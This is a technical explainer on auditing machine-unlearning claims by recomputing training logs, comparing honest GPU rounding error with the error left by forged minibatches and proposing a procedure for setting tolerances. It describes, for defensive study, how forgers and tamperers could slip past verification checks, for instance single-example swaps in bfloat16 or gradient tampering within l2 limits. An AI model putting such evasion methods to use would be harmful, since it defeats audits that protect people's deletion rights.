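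Minibatch size had little effect, changing each network's error by at most a factor of ten between minibatches of 50 and 2,000 examples. This is consistent with a few weights rounding to an adjacent value, because the gap between adjacent values depends on the size of the weight, not on the number of examples. The number of parameters did not predict the error either. The transformer had larger errors than VGG-mini, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

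Rounding in the 16-bit formats affects the whole gradient. In bfloat16, a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. If a gradient of length 1 is off by that much, a learning rate of 0.01 produces an error of 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the checkpoint, close to the error measured for LeNet. Float16 rounds eight times more finely, and its measured errors were smaller than bfloat16's by factors of 7.4 for LeNet and 8.1 for VGG-mini. The fully connected network fits this pattern less well, with a factor of 29.

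### Recomputing on a different machine

Suliman and colleagues also trained LeNet on one GPU and recomputed the log on another, using an RTX 4090 (a consumer card) and a Tesla V100 (an older data-center card). The recomputation error had the same order of magnitude whichever card did the training.

| LeNet on MNIST, binary32 | Same GPU | Other GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on, minibatch of 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
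| Auto-tuning on, minibatch of 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic mode, minibatch of 100 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic mode switches auto-tuning off, which removes the error on the original GPU. But the error between the two GPUs was ten times larger than with auto-tuning on. Suliman and colleagues do not explain this increase. They decline to say what determines the size of any of these errors because NVIDIA does not publish the code that chooses and runs the kernels.

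The honest error of one small network therefore ranges from zero to almost 10⁻⁴, depending on the GPU, the software settings and the number format. A forging error of 10⁻⁶ would be noticeable on the original machine in binary32 but not in bfloat16. A forging error is thus hard to interpret without measuring the honest error under the same conditions, and a number copied from the table is not enough to set a tolerance.

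### How far forged steps miss

Suliman and colleagues created their forgeries mainly with the random search of Thudi and colleagues. They also tested a 2024 method by Binchi Zhang and others that replaces each unwanted example with its nearest neighbor of the same class. The two methods performed about equally well.

The result depended heavily on the forging fraction, the share of the minibatch that the forger has to replace. To see how the errors changed during training, Suliman and colleagues took a minibatch, computed the update it would cause at checkpoints throughout the run, and forged each of those updates. They compared the errors with the largest honest error for the same network and format:

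| Examples replaced | Format | Forging error compared with honest error |
|---|---|---|
| All | binary32 and float16 | at least 10,000 times larger |
| All | bfloat16 | about 100 times larger |
| 1 of 2,000 | binary32 | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| 1 of 100 | float16 | also varied widely, from about 10 times larger upward |
| 1 of 100 | bfloat16 | about the same size to 10 times larger |

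A forger who replaces the whole minibatch has no realistic chance of fooling a verifier who knows how large honest recomputation error is. Even in bfloat16, where this error is thousands of times larger than in binary32, the forgery's error is about 100 times the honest one.

Replacing one example is much easier than replacing the whole minibatch because the unchanged examples contribute the same gradients to both versions. If the forger replaces k examples at random, the gradient differences partly cancel, so the total error grows roughly as √k. Replacing all 2,000 examples should therefore produce an error about 45 times larger than replacing one. Searching for the best replacement widens this gap, because a forger with 60,000 images can try nearly all of them in place of a single example but only a tiny fraction of the possible minibatches of 2,000.

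The smallest forging fraction is usually the relevant one for a deletion request, since a single person's photograph appears only once in a minibatch. A model owner who has to remove a whole website's articles or a photographer's portfolio may need to replace many examples in the same minibatch, and the errors rise quickly as more are replaced.

These comparisons cover only the two search methods that existed, random sampling and picking the nearest neighbor within a class, both of which draw replacements from the existing dataset. *zkUnlearner* designs its defenses around the same two methods. A better search could find closer substitutes, and invented images with invalid pixels have already come within about 10⁻⁷. The attacks measured so far leave a visible error, but other approximate forgeries might not.

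### Why some examples are easier to replace

With one example replaced, the errors in binary32 differed by a factor of up to about 10,000 between cases. MNIST images of the same digit are more alike than CIFAR10 images of the same class, but Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between the distance from one image to another and the forging error. Having a similar image in the dataset therefore did not appear to make an image easier to forge.

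The forging error rose with the example's loss. At a given checkpoint, forgeries came close for examples the network already handled well and missed by a wide margin for those it handled badly. LeNet and the transformer both showed this pattern.

In a classifier, an example's gradient is computed from the difference between the predicted probability and the label. An untrained network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of about 0.1, so the difference is 0.9 and the loss is 2.3. Once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, both the difference and the loss are about 0.001, and the gradient shrinks by a factor of roughly 900 if nothing else changes. The forger can then swap in another example that the network has also learned, even if the two images look nothing alike, because both gradients are small.

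Suppose that early in training the best available substitute has a gradient that differs from the original's by 5. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a minibatch of 2,000, the forging error is

(0.01 / 2,000) × 5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 2,500 times LeNet's honest error on one machine. If both gradients later shrink by a factor of 900, the forging error falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, only three times the honest error. The same substitution that fails badly in the first epoch nearly passes in the last.

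The owner needs every forged step to pass, including the one in the first epoch, when the network has learned little. Even if the first epoch were no harder to forge than the others, each additional step would make a failure more likely. If each step in a ten-epoch run had an independent 90% chance of passing, all ten would pass only 35% of the time.

The owner does not choose the example either. A deletion request may concern a typical image that the network learned quickly, or an unusual or mislabeled one that it never fitted. If the network never fitted the image, the gradient stays large, and forgery is not easy at any stage of training.

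The forger's best case is still bfloat16 training with one example replaced. The forging errors were at most about ten times the ordinary recomputation error, so a verifier who allowed a modest safety margin could accept some of these forgeries. Suliman and colleagues tested this with minibatches of 100. A larger minibatch would reduce the forging error in proportion to its size, but would probably change the ordinary recomputation error little.

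### The earlier figure of 10⁻⁶

Thudi and colleagues reported forging errors of around 10⁻⁶ on LeNet5, which seems to contradict these results. Honest recomputation across an RTX 4090 and a V100 in deterministic mode produces an error of the same size, so if the figure is right, a verifier using that setup could not distinguish the forgery from an honest log. The figure leaves out hardware noise, but including it would not help the verifier much, because two independent errors of 10⁻⁶ combine to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The forgery would be easier to detect under other conditions, since 10⁻⁶ is ten times the error between the two GPUs with auto-tuning on and a hundred times the error on a single GPU.

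However, later experiments with the same kind of search produced much larger errors. Baluta and colleagues found an average error of 0.0094 on LeNet5. Suliman and colleagues reported that the errors of existing attacks are five orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁷, or about 0.01. All three groups used a learning rate of 0.01, so the learning rate cannot explain a difference of four orders of magnitude.

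Minibatch size explains only a little of the difference in error. Thudi and colleagues used minibatches of 1,000 examples, while Baluta and colleagues used 64. The distance between two random minibatches' updates shrinks as 1/√b, where b is the minibatch size, so going from 64 to 1,000 should divide the error by about four, to roughly 0.0024. That is still more than 2,000 times the error Thudi and colleagues reported.

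The forging fraction does not explain the small error either. Thudi and colleagues drew whole new minibatches, so nearly every example changed. Swapping only one image in a minibatch of 1,000 would give an error of 10⁻⁶ if the two gradients differed by 0.1, which is an unremarkable difference. The stage of training is also an unlikely explanation. A well-trained network has smaller gradients, but they chose checkpoints at random from those saved after each epoch, and the error was always around 10⁻⁶.

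The remaining possible explanation is how the papers measure distance. All three specify the l2 norm, but the numbers from Thudi and colleagues look more like a squared distance. The square of 0.0024 is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is between the two values they report for large minibatches, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. They also found that the error falls roughly as 1/b with minibatch size b, as a squared distance would. Averaging over the parameters could produce a similar value, because a distance of 0.0024 spread evenly over 61,706 parameters puts each one off by about 10⁻⁵. However, this average would fall as 1/√b rather than 1/b.

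This is an inference from published figures, and only checking the original code could settle it. Differences in how the groups scaled the pixel values could also have changed the gradients. In any case, 10⁻⁶ is a poor guide to what the random search achieves when it replaces a whole minibatch. Suliman and colleagues ran that search and the honest recomputations on the same logs, so their comparison is more reliable than one between numbers from different papers.

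### Recomputation error in language models

The largest network in these experiments had 5.7 million parameters, while current language models have billions. Developers also train those models on many GPUs at once, usually with the Adam optimizer instead of plain SGD.

Adam can magnify a small discrepancy. It divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, plus a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Suppose that at the first step one machine computes a gradient of 10⁻⁹ for some parameter and another computes −10⁻⁹. With a learning rate of 0.001, the machines' values for that parameter would differ by 2 × 10⁻¹² after an SGD step and by about 0.0002 after an Adam step, roughly a hundred million times as much. Adam would also change forging errors, since it applies the same division to a substitute's small gradient differences. The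 ratios that Suliman and colleagues measured for SGD may therefore not hold for Adam.

Experiments on somewhat larger models confirm that training on different GPUs gives different results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They fixed the software version and random seed and turned on the deterministic settings, but three types of NVIDIA GPU still produced different weights.

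They also found a way to remove the error. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic, rounds intermediate results to 32 bits, and records which way it rounded any result close to a rounding boundary. The auditor copies those decisions and gets exactly the same weights on another type of GPU. The trainer has to adopt this method before the run begins, as with other reproducible training methods.

In current language models, much of the noise on a single machine comes from attention, the operation that relates each word to the others, because the software often computes its gradients with atomic additions, which follow no fixed order. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated this computation ten times on identical bfloat16 inputs, using NVIDIA H800 GPUs. The largest deviation in any gradient entry averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every word could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when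 words could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. The deviation was zero in both cases when they ran the computation in deterministic mode.

Those two values are 2⁻¹² and 2⁻¹¹, the gaps between neighboring bfloat16 numbers near 0.05 and 0.1, so the worst entry was probably off by a single rounding step. These values are not comparable with the l2 errors above, because they describe one entry in one operation's gradient on random inputs, before any weight update.

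Making attention deterministic can reduce its speed by up to 37.9%, because the GPU has to wait to add contributions in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues recovered part of this loss by rearranging the work, which made deterministic attention up to 1.28 times faster. They describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. If the owner trained this way, a verifier with the same hardware and software can expect zero error when recomputing an honest training run, so even a very small forging error would be visible.

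Without it, the noise builds up over a run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the training of a billion-parameter language model, starting from exactly the same weights and using the same data in the same order. Runs repeated this way had different weights after a single step. Chang and colleagues suspect the attention computation caused this but did not isolate it.

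By the end of training, after 69,369 steps, the repeats were almost as far from the original as two models trained from different random seeds are from each other. Relative to the size of the weights, the distances were 1.34 and 1.42. The second is about √2, the relative distance between two orthogonal vectors of equal length. The two repeats used the same kind of hardware as each other and still ended 1.32 apart. All the runs performed about equally well on text they had not trained on.

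A verifier who starts every check from a logged checkpoint measures only one step's error. Chang and colleagues do not report that error, so their work does not show that it is large. The results matter most for logs with few checkpoints. After only 2,500 steps, the repeats were already about 85% as far from the original as a model trained with a different seed. A verifier who had only the starting weights and the checkpoint from step 2,500 would find an honest recomputation almost as far off as a run with a different seed, and a forgery could easily be no further off than that.

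## What tolerance can a verifier defend?

A verifier needs a tolerance high enough to avoid accusing honest owners of fraud but low enough to catch forged deletions. The verifier therefore needs a reason for the chosen value that both the owner and the person who asked for deletion could check. Researchers have argued for accepting no error, as much error as honest recomputation produces, or any error below a small fixed number.

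### Three policies

Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, since training with the same seeds, software and hardware should repeat exactly. This policy needs no calibration, and any approximate forgery that leaves a visible error fails.

The burden falls on honest owners, who must rule out auto-tuning and atomic additions before training begins. Someone must also be able to rebuild the same environment when a dispute arises, perhaps years later. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. The mode stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

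Suliman and colleagues would set the tolerance no higher than the largest error they observe in honest recomputation, because a much larger error has no innocent explanation. Most known forgeries have errors at least ten times too large to pass. But the verifier has to measure honest error for each combination of network, number format, GPU and settings, and cannot set the tolerance below it without rejecting honest training. In bfloat16, that tolerance may be too loose to catch a forger who replaces a single example.

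The third policy is a fixed number, chosen without measuring honest error. Its main advantage is simplicity, since it treats all owners alike and the verifier needs no collection of GPUs. If the number is large enough, the verifier will almost never reject an honest log, and it would still catch an owner who made up checkpoints at random. But with a tolerance of 0.01 for LeNet5, it would accept Baluta and colleagues' average whole-minibatch forgery, which had an error of 0.0094. Honest error on a single GPU is about a million times smaller than that tolerance. An owner who knows the tolerance beforehand can also exploit it.

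Rounding theory offers a way to justify a number without measuring anything. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, calculated how much rounding error each operation in a finished model could produce. If a computer adds k + 1 numbers in sequence, the error is at most about

k · u · (the sum of their magnitudes)

where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in binary32. Individual errors partly cancel, so a tighter limit of about 4u√k times the same sum holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 1,000 numbers, the two limits are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the sum.

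Real differences between GPUs were smaller still. In the two language models that Yao and colleagues tested, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical limits. A cheat can exploit that gap. The researchers' attempts to change BERT-large's answers within the worst-case limits succeeded 15–59% of the time, depending on how close the target answer was to the model's own. Under the tighter theoretical limits, no attempts succeeded on BERT-large, but up to 2.4% did on Qwen3-8B. No attempt succeeded under the measured thresholds, even when they were tripled, and none of 1,000 honest runs per model raised a false alarm. A worst-case limit protects honest owners, but a verifier needs measurements to set a tolerance close to the actual noise.

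### An honest V100 log on an RTX 4090

Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who owns an RTX 4090 and measures honest error for LeNet on it. Repeated runs differ by up to 10⁻⁸, so the verifier adopts that as the tolerance. An honest owner then submits a log from a Tesla V100. The paper's discussion puts the resulting error at 10⁻⁶, but that figure comes from runs in deterministic mode, while the 10⁻⁸ comes from runs with auto-tuning. With auto-tuning on, the paper's tables give an error of 10⁻⁷ between the two cards. The honest owner fails either way, because the error exceeds the tolerance by a factor of ten or a hundred.

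The verifier could raise the tolerance, but this also helps a forger. If the forger swaps one example, the tolerance determines the largest gradient difference that can pass. The table lists this limit for each tolerance at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Tolerance | Honest V100 log, auto-tuning on | Honest V100 log, deterministic mode | Gradient difference that passes, minibatch of 100 | Gradient difference that passes, minibatch of 2,000 |
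|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | rejected | rejected | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 10⁻⁷ | accepted | rejected | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁶ | accepted | accepted | 0.01 | 0.2 |

In the earlier example, the substitute's gradient differed by 5 at the start of training and by about 0.0056 at the end. With a minibatch of 100, these differences give errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Under a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the late forgery passes and the early one fails, so the owner would still be caught. But a forger whose example was easy from the start might pass the early step too.

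A better solution is to recompute the log on a V100. In deterministic mode, an honest log then has zero error, so the verifier doesn't need to choose between the rows of the table. To justify a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶, the verifier would need trustworthy logs from a V100 anyway, and a verifier with enough time on one to produce those logs can often also check at least some of the disputed steps.

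The tolerance must therefore fit the pair of machines, which gives a dishonest owner a reason to lie about the hardware. An owner who trained on an RTX 4090 could claim to have used a V100 and ask for the looser tolerance. The verifier can test that claim by recomputing a few steps on a V100 in the declared software environment. If the owner says the run was deterministic and the V100 does not reproduce it exactly, the claim is false or the log is wrong.

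### Which distance to measure

The l2 norm combines the errors in all the parameters into one number, so it doesn't show how they are distributed. If LeNet's weights are around 0.05, an l2 error of 10⁻⁶ could mean that every weight moved to a neighboring binary32 number, or that a single weight moved by about 250 such steps. A verifier who knows what honest errors look like could tell these cases apart by also limiting the largest change in any one parameter.

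*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of errors. Its verifier replays training up to a logged checkpoint, then computes the gradient for the same minibatch twice, once at the replayed parameters and once at the logged ones. The sizes of the entry-by-entry differences between the two gradients must stay below set limits at a series of percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. These limits were measured in honest runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. *OVIG* uses gradients because steps such as clipping, which caps the size of an update, can shrink an error before it reaches the weights.

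They compared the percentile limits with an l2 limit by tampering with gradients to change a model's answers on chosen examples, as strongly as each limit allowed. Under the l2 limit, 60% of attempts on the image classifier ResNet-152 succeeded when the verifier had a checkpoint for every step, and every attempt on the language model Qwen3-4B succeeded when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. No attempt succeeded under the percentile limits.

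These attempts altered gradients directly, so they are only indirect evidence about forged minibatches. In a closer test, Su and colleagues changed the declared data, for instance by replacing one token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's input. The resulting differences averaged at least 700 times the limits. But the team did not search for the replacement with the closest gradient, which a forger would do.

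They found that honest error was largest early in training, so limits measured over the first 100 steps were generous for the rest of the run. Generous limits protect honest owners, but forgeries come closest late in training. A verifier worried about forging should therefore measure honest error separately at several stages of training.

The same argument favors separate tolerances for different layers. Srivastava and colleagues compared GPUs and found that convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image, differed more than normalization layers, which rescale their inputs. A single limit for the whole network has to allow for the noisiest layer, so an error in a quieter layer can go undetected. Yao and colleagues go further and set thresholds for each operation. A verifier doing this for training would need the intermediate results of a step, which an ordinary training log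 does not contain.

### Why small error rates add up

Each check gives an honest log another chance to fail. If an honest step exceeds the tolerance with probability p, and the steps are independent, a log of 10,000 steps passes with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For 99% of honest logs to pass,

p ≤ 1 − 0.99^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.000001

so at most about one honest step in a million may exceed the tolerance.

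| Honest steps that exceed the tolerance | Honest logs accepted, 100 steps checked | Honest logs accepted, 10,000 steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

Setting a separate tolerance for each layer makes the requirement stricter. With ten layers there are 100,000 comparisons, so if their errors are independent, each can fail only about once in ten million times.

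Published tests fall far short of establishing such rates. Su and colleagues took limits directly from the first 100 steps, and up to 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps failed. At that rate, an honest log would almost never pass all of 10,000 checks. In practice they triple the limits, and none of the 800 honest intervals in each of their attack tests then failed. However, 800 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.4%. When they applied tripled limits from one fine-tuning dataset to another, 1.1% of honest intervals failed.

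A verifier can calculate how many measurements it needs. Suppose the tolerance is the largest of n honest errors, and the audit will check m more honest steps under the same conditions. Each of the n + m errors is equally likely to be the largest, and the whole audit passes if the largest is among the first n, so the chance of passing is n/(n + m). Recomputing a run of 6,000 steps ten times gives 60,000 measurements. If they were independent, an honest log of 10,000 steps would pass 86% of the time. To reach 99%, the verifier would need 990,000 measurements.

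A safety factor can replace some of this work. Tripling the tolerance does little harm when a forger replaces a whole minibatch in binary32, because the resulting errors are still far too large to pass. But if the forger replaces only one example in bfloat16, the tripled tolerance would accept some forgeries that the original would reject.

The verifier could also recompute any step that fails. If random variation, such as auto-tuning, makes an honest step fail once in 1,000 checks, the step would fail two independent checks once in a million. A forged step with an error ten times the tolerance would fail every time. Recomputing does not help when an honest step fails because of a different GPU, since that error recurs.

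A verifier should not simply ignore a few failed steps. Tolerating failures in 0.1% of 10,000 steps means ignoring ten, which is exactly how many an owner needs to forge after deleting one image from a ten-epoch run.

Checking fewer steps reduces false accusations, but the verifier may miss the forgery. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate in *ReplayAudit* that ten random checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of hitting a single bad step, and a 41% chance of hitting at least one if ten steps are bad. In the 6,000-step run, where the owner forges ten steps, the verifier would have to check about 1,550 steps, or 26% of the log, for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them.

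Xia and colleagues also use the reported losses and update sizes to choose which steps to check. This shortened some of their audits by 49% and 67%, but lengthened another by 38% when the bad steps did not look unusual. A forger doesn't change the checkpoints, so update sizes don't help a verifier find the forged steps.

### Declaring the setup in advance

If the owner can describe the hardware and software after a dispute begins, they can choose the description that allows the most error. Having the owner declare both before training prevents this.

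*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests what the declaration has to include. In its experiment, running a trained model on the same input gave identical bits when four things stayed the same: the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and its associated routine, and the number of GPUs sharing each matrix multiplication. Assigning different layers to different GPUs had no effect, because passing a result between GPUs does not change it.

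Each training step depends on more than the weights, so Xia and colleagues save the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the dataset. With this state and deterministic settings, they replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps in bfloat16 on language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit. They trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

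A verifier who can replay such a run exactly can require zero error, so the forger cannot exploit the larger noise in bfloat16.

The owner should also commit to the log before learning which steps the verifier will check. In the system of Xia and colleagues, the owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole log before the verifier draws steps at random. Any later change to the log would change the fingerprint. The fingerprint does not show that the log was true when the owner committed to it, so the verifier still has to replay the selected steps.

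### Bringing honest error down to zero

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where one machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility, where different machines also give the same result as each other. Most training software offers only determinism, which is enough for a verifier who has the owner's type of GPU. Some developers already train deterministically. For example, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic end to end.

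If the verifier's hardware differs from the trainer's, the trainer can supply the rounding records that Srivastava and colleagues describe, which log how it rounded 64-bit results to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so they round to the same 32-bit number. They can still round differently when the result falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

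Suppose results are rounded to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999999 and the verifier's computes 2.5000001, they round to 2 and 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "down", and the verifier rounds 2.5000001 down to 2. But the verifier should not copy every rounding direction. If the trainer computes 2.0000001 and the verifier 1.9999999, both already round to 2, and rounding down would give the verifier 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only near the halfway point and marks all other results "ignore".

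In tests on ResNet-50 and GPT-2, the method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and verification 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The records are large, even though five entries fit into one byte. After compression, they took up 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. At that rate, training ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, would produce 7.5 terabytes of records. The verifier used very few of the recorded directions, about 25 per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, but no one knows how to predict which ones a future verifier will need.

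A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions. With 25 close calls in a step, they could produce 2²⁵, or about 34 million, versions, far fewer than they would need for a chance match in millions of parameters. The verifier should still follow a recorded direction only if its own 64-bit result is also close to halfway, and should treat an unusual number of corrections as a warning.

The other approach is to make all machines add in the same order. RepOps, a library that the company Gensyn introduced in *Verde*, does this for the operations in a neural network. A matrix multiplication computes many separate sums, which the GPU can start in any order without affecting the results. RepOps lets the GPU compute these sums in parallel but adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order.

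The slowdown depends on the hardware and the model. Training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer. The 2025 version worked only in binary32 and only on a single GPU.

*Verde* criticizes rounding records because they are so large and because nothing guarantees that results from different GPUs will differ only in the extra digits of the 64-bit format. It reports their size as 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues measured that figure on the version with 117 million, and the records for the larger model would be larger.

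Donaghy and colleagues later extended RepOps to a cluster of GPUs for OPEN-1B. Besides the order of addition, they had to deal with numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple's GPUs replace with zero and NVIDIA's normally keep. They made every machine replace these numbers with zero. They also calculated each random number directly from a seed and a position, since different GPUs produce different random sequences from the same seed. No volunteer could replay the whole run on a home computer, so the team invites many people to check individual steps.

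All these methods require the owner to prepare before training. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the work on the verifier instead. The researchers ran tests to find out how NVIDIA GPUs round and the order in which they add numbers, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The tests covered three GPU generations and several 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The V100 is older than all three, so the results do not settle the case above. A verifier would also have to reproduce the other operations in a training step.

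| Method | Machines that agree exactly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode | Same GPU model and software | Slower training, with attention up to 37.9% slower |
| Rounding records | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 20–40% more training time, and 20–96 megabytes per step |
| RepOps in *Verde* | NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time | 67–374% more training time for a model of about a billion parameters |
| RepOps in OPEN-1B | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | Training at about a fifth of normal speed |
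| *Hawkeye* | An ordinary processor and an NVIDIA GPU, for matrix multiplication | Falls on the verifier |

### A procedure for setting the tolerance

The following procedure is a synthesis of this research. No single paper proposes all of it.

1. Before training, the owner declares the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and deterministic settings. The owner saves everything needed to resume from each checkpoint, and publishes a fingerprint of the complete log when training ends.

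2. The verifier rebuilds the declared setup and trains a small model of the same kind twice. If the two runs match exactly, the verifier sets the tolerance to zero for logs that declare this setup. The same applies if the owner used rounding records or reproducible operations and the verifier's own test confirms that they work.

3. If an exact match is impossible, the verifier measures honest error by training on the declared hardware and recomputing on the machine that will do the audit. The disputed log cannot supply these measurements, because any forged steps in it would raise the tolerance.

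4. The verifier repeats the measurements at several stages of training, and keeps the results for different layers separate if their noise differs. An l2 limit for the whole model can serve as a first check, with limits on individual parameters or percentiles as a second.

5. The verifier decides what share of honest logs the audit may reject, and divides it by the number of comparisons to get the failure rate allowed for each. If there are too few measurements to establish that rate, the verifier adds a safety factor and states it openly.

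6. The verifier then tries to forge steps from its own honest log, using the best known search and replacing one example at a time. If some forgeries pass, the verifier reports how many and at which stage of training. The remedy is to reduce the honest error, for instance by renting the original type of GPU, because lowering the tolerance would reject honest owners.

7. The verifier commits to the tolerance before seeing the disputed log, and reveals it only after the owner has committed to the log. This prevents either side from adjusting its numbers to fit the other's.

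8. If a step fails, the verifier recomputes it several times, on the declared hardware if possible. The final report gives the size of the error next to the honest errors for the same stage and setup, so that a court or regulator can see how far apart they are.

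## Does approximate forging still defeat an audit?

An approximate forgery can still defeat some audits, depending on what the auditor checks. The owner does not change the checkpoints, so an auditor who looks only at the finished model sees no difference. An auditor who recomputes training steps can detect a forging error. A cryptographic proof allows no error, but an owner who is allowed to choose the minibatches can get around it by retraining.

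| Audit | What the forgery has to match | Can an approximate forgery pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Final model only | Nothing, because the model stays the same | Yes |
| Random sample of steps | The next checkpoint, within the tolerance, at any forged step in the sample | Often, if the owner forged few steps |
| Every step | The next checkpoint, within the tolerance, at every forged step | Rarely; the best case is bfloat16 with one example replaced |
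| Cryptographic proof of every step | The old checkpoints exactly, unless the owner retrains | Not with the old checkpoints, but retraining with chosen minibatches can pass |

### Inspecting only the final model

The forged log and the true log end at the same weights, so no test of those weights can distinguish the logs. Ordinary performance tests are also a weak check on training. Su and colleagues tampered with training runs of the image classifier ResNet-152 to change its answers on ten chosen images. All ten attempts succeeded, and overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

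Some cryptographic systems also certify only the final model. The "proof of training" for language models in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows only that a model with committed weights reaches a claimed score on a set of evaluation texts. An owner who kept the old model could honestly produce that proof regardless of the model's training data.

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behavior whether a particular example was in its training data. In 2022 Zhifeng Kong, Amrita Roy Chowdhury and Kamalika Chaudhuri argued that a model's owner could use forging to refute a claim that an example was used. The owner forges the training steps that used the example and presents a log that omits it. The models along the forged path are too similar to the originals for membership inference to distinguish those trained on the example from those that were not.

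Baluta and colleagues reply that anyone who recomputes the log can see the mismatch. In earlier forgeries, individual parameters were off by as much as 0.001, whereas adding the same gradients in a different order in 64-bit arithmetic changed the total by only about 10⁻¹⁴. Suliman and colleagues likewise found most forging errors detectable. The refutation therefore works only if the judge accepts a loose match. But rejecting the owner's log does not prove the accusation. Sharma (2026) explains in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* that membership inference gives a score, and that bounding its rate of false accusations requires a comparison model trained without the disputed record.

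### Recomputing a sample of steps

Suppose the owner forged k of the log's T steps and the verifier draws s different steps at random. The owner escapes only if all s of them come from the T − k honest steps, so

P(detection) = 1 − C(T − k, s) / C(T, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. When k is small compared with T, this is close to 1 − (1 − s/T)ᵏ. For the 6,000-step run, the formula gives these chances:

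| Steps checked | 1 forged step | 10 forged steps | 100 forged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (1%) | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 300 (5%) | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 600 (10%) | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 (50%) | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Only steps whose error exceeds the tolerance count toward k. If seven of the ten forged steps have errors within the tolerance, k is 3, and checking 600 steps has a 27% chance of catching the owner.

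The column for one forged step matters most for language models, which are often trained on each text only once. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, just under one epoch. An owner hiding one document used in such a run might need to forge only one step, and the verifier's chance of finding it would equal the share of the log checked.

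Choi and colleagues also devised a check that uses less compute and covers the whole log. A model's loss on a text tends to be unusually low just after the model trains on it, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint has temporarily memorized the data listed just before it. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute of the original run. But a 1,000-step segment of their run holds about 490 million tokens, so swapping a 1,000-token document changes only about two millionths of the segment. They accept that an audit using much less compute than retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples.

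A penalty can partly make up for a low chance of detection. In Su and colleagues' system, the trainer pays a deposit and loses it if they fail an audit. For a fine-tuning job of a million steps, Su and colleagues calculate that the deposit must be about $2,436 if auditors check 1% of the log, or $256 if they check 10%. However, no deposit works unless a cheat is more likely to fail the audit than an honest trainer, who they assume fails 0.5% of the time. If one step in 6,000 is forged, the verifier would have to check more than 30 steps to have over a 0.5% chance of catching it.

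### Recomputing every step

An auditor who recomputes the whole log will check every forged step, so whether the forgery passes depends on how much error the auditor tolerates. Even a tolerance wide enough to allow for the rounding error in honest training rarely lets a forged step pass, except in bfloat16 training with one example replaced.

Baluta and colleagues suggest, from the results of their bit test at about 20 binary places, that any search within the dataset is unlikely to find a forgery more precise than about 10⁻⁶ at the tested checkpoints. This argument is less rigorous than their theorem because the test rules out only equal gradient totals. Two unequal totals may be just one unit apart, and an audit with a small tolerance would accept them.

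### Does a small mismatch persist?

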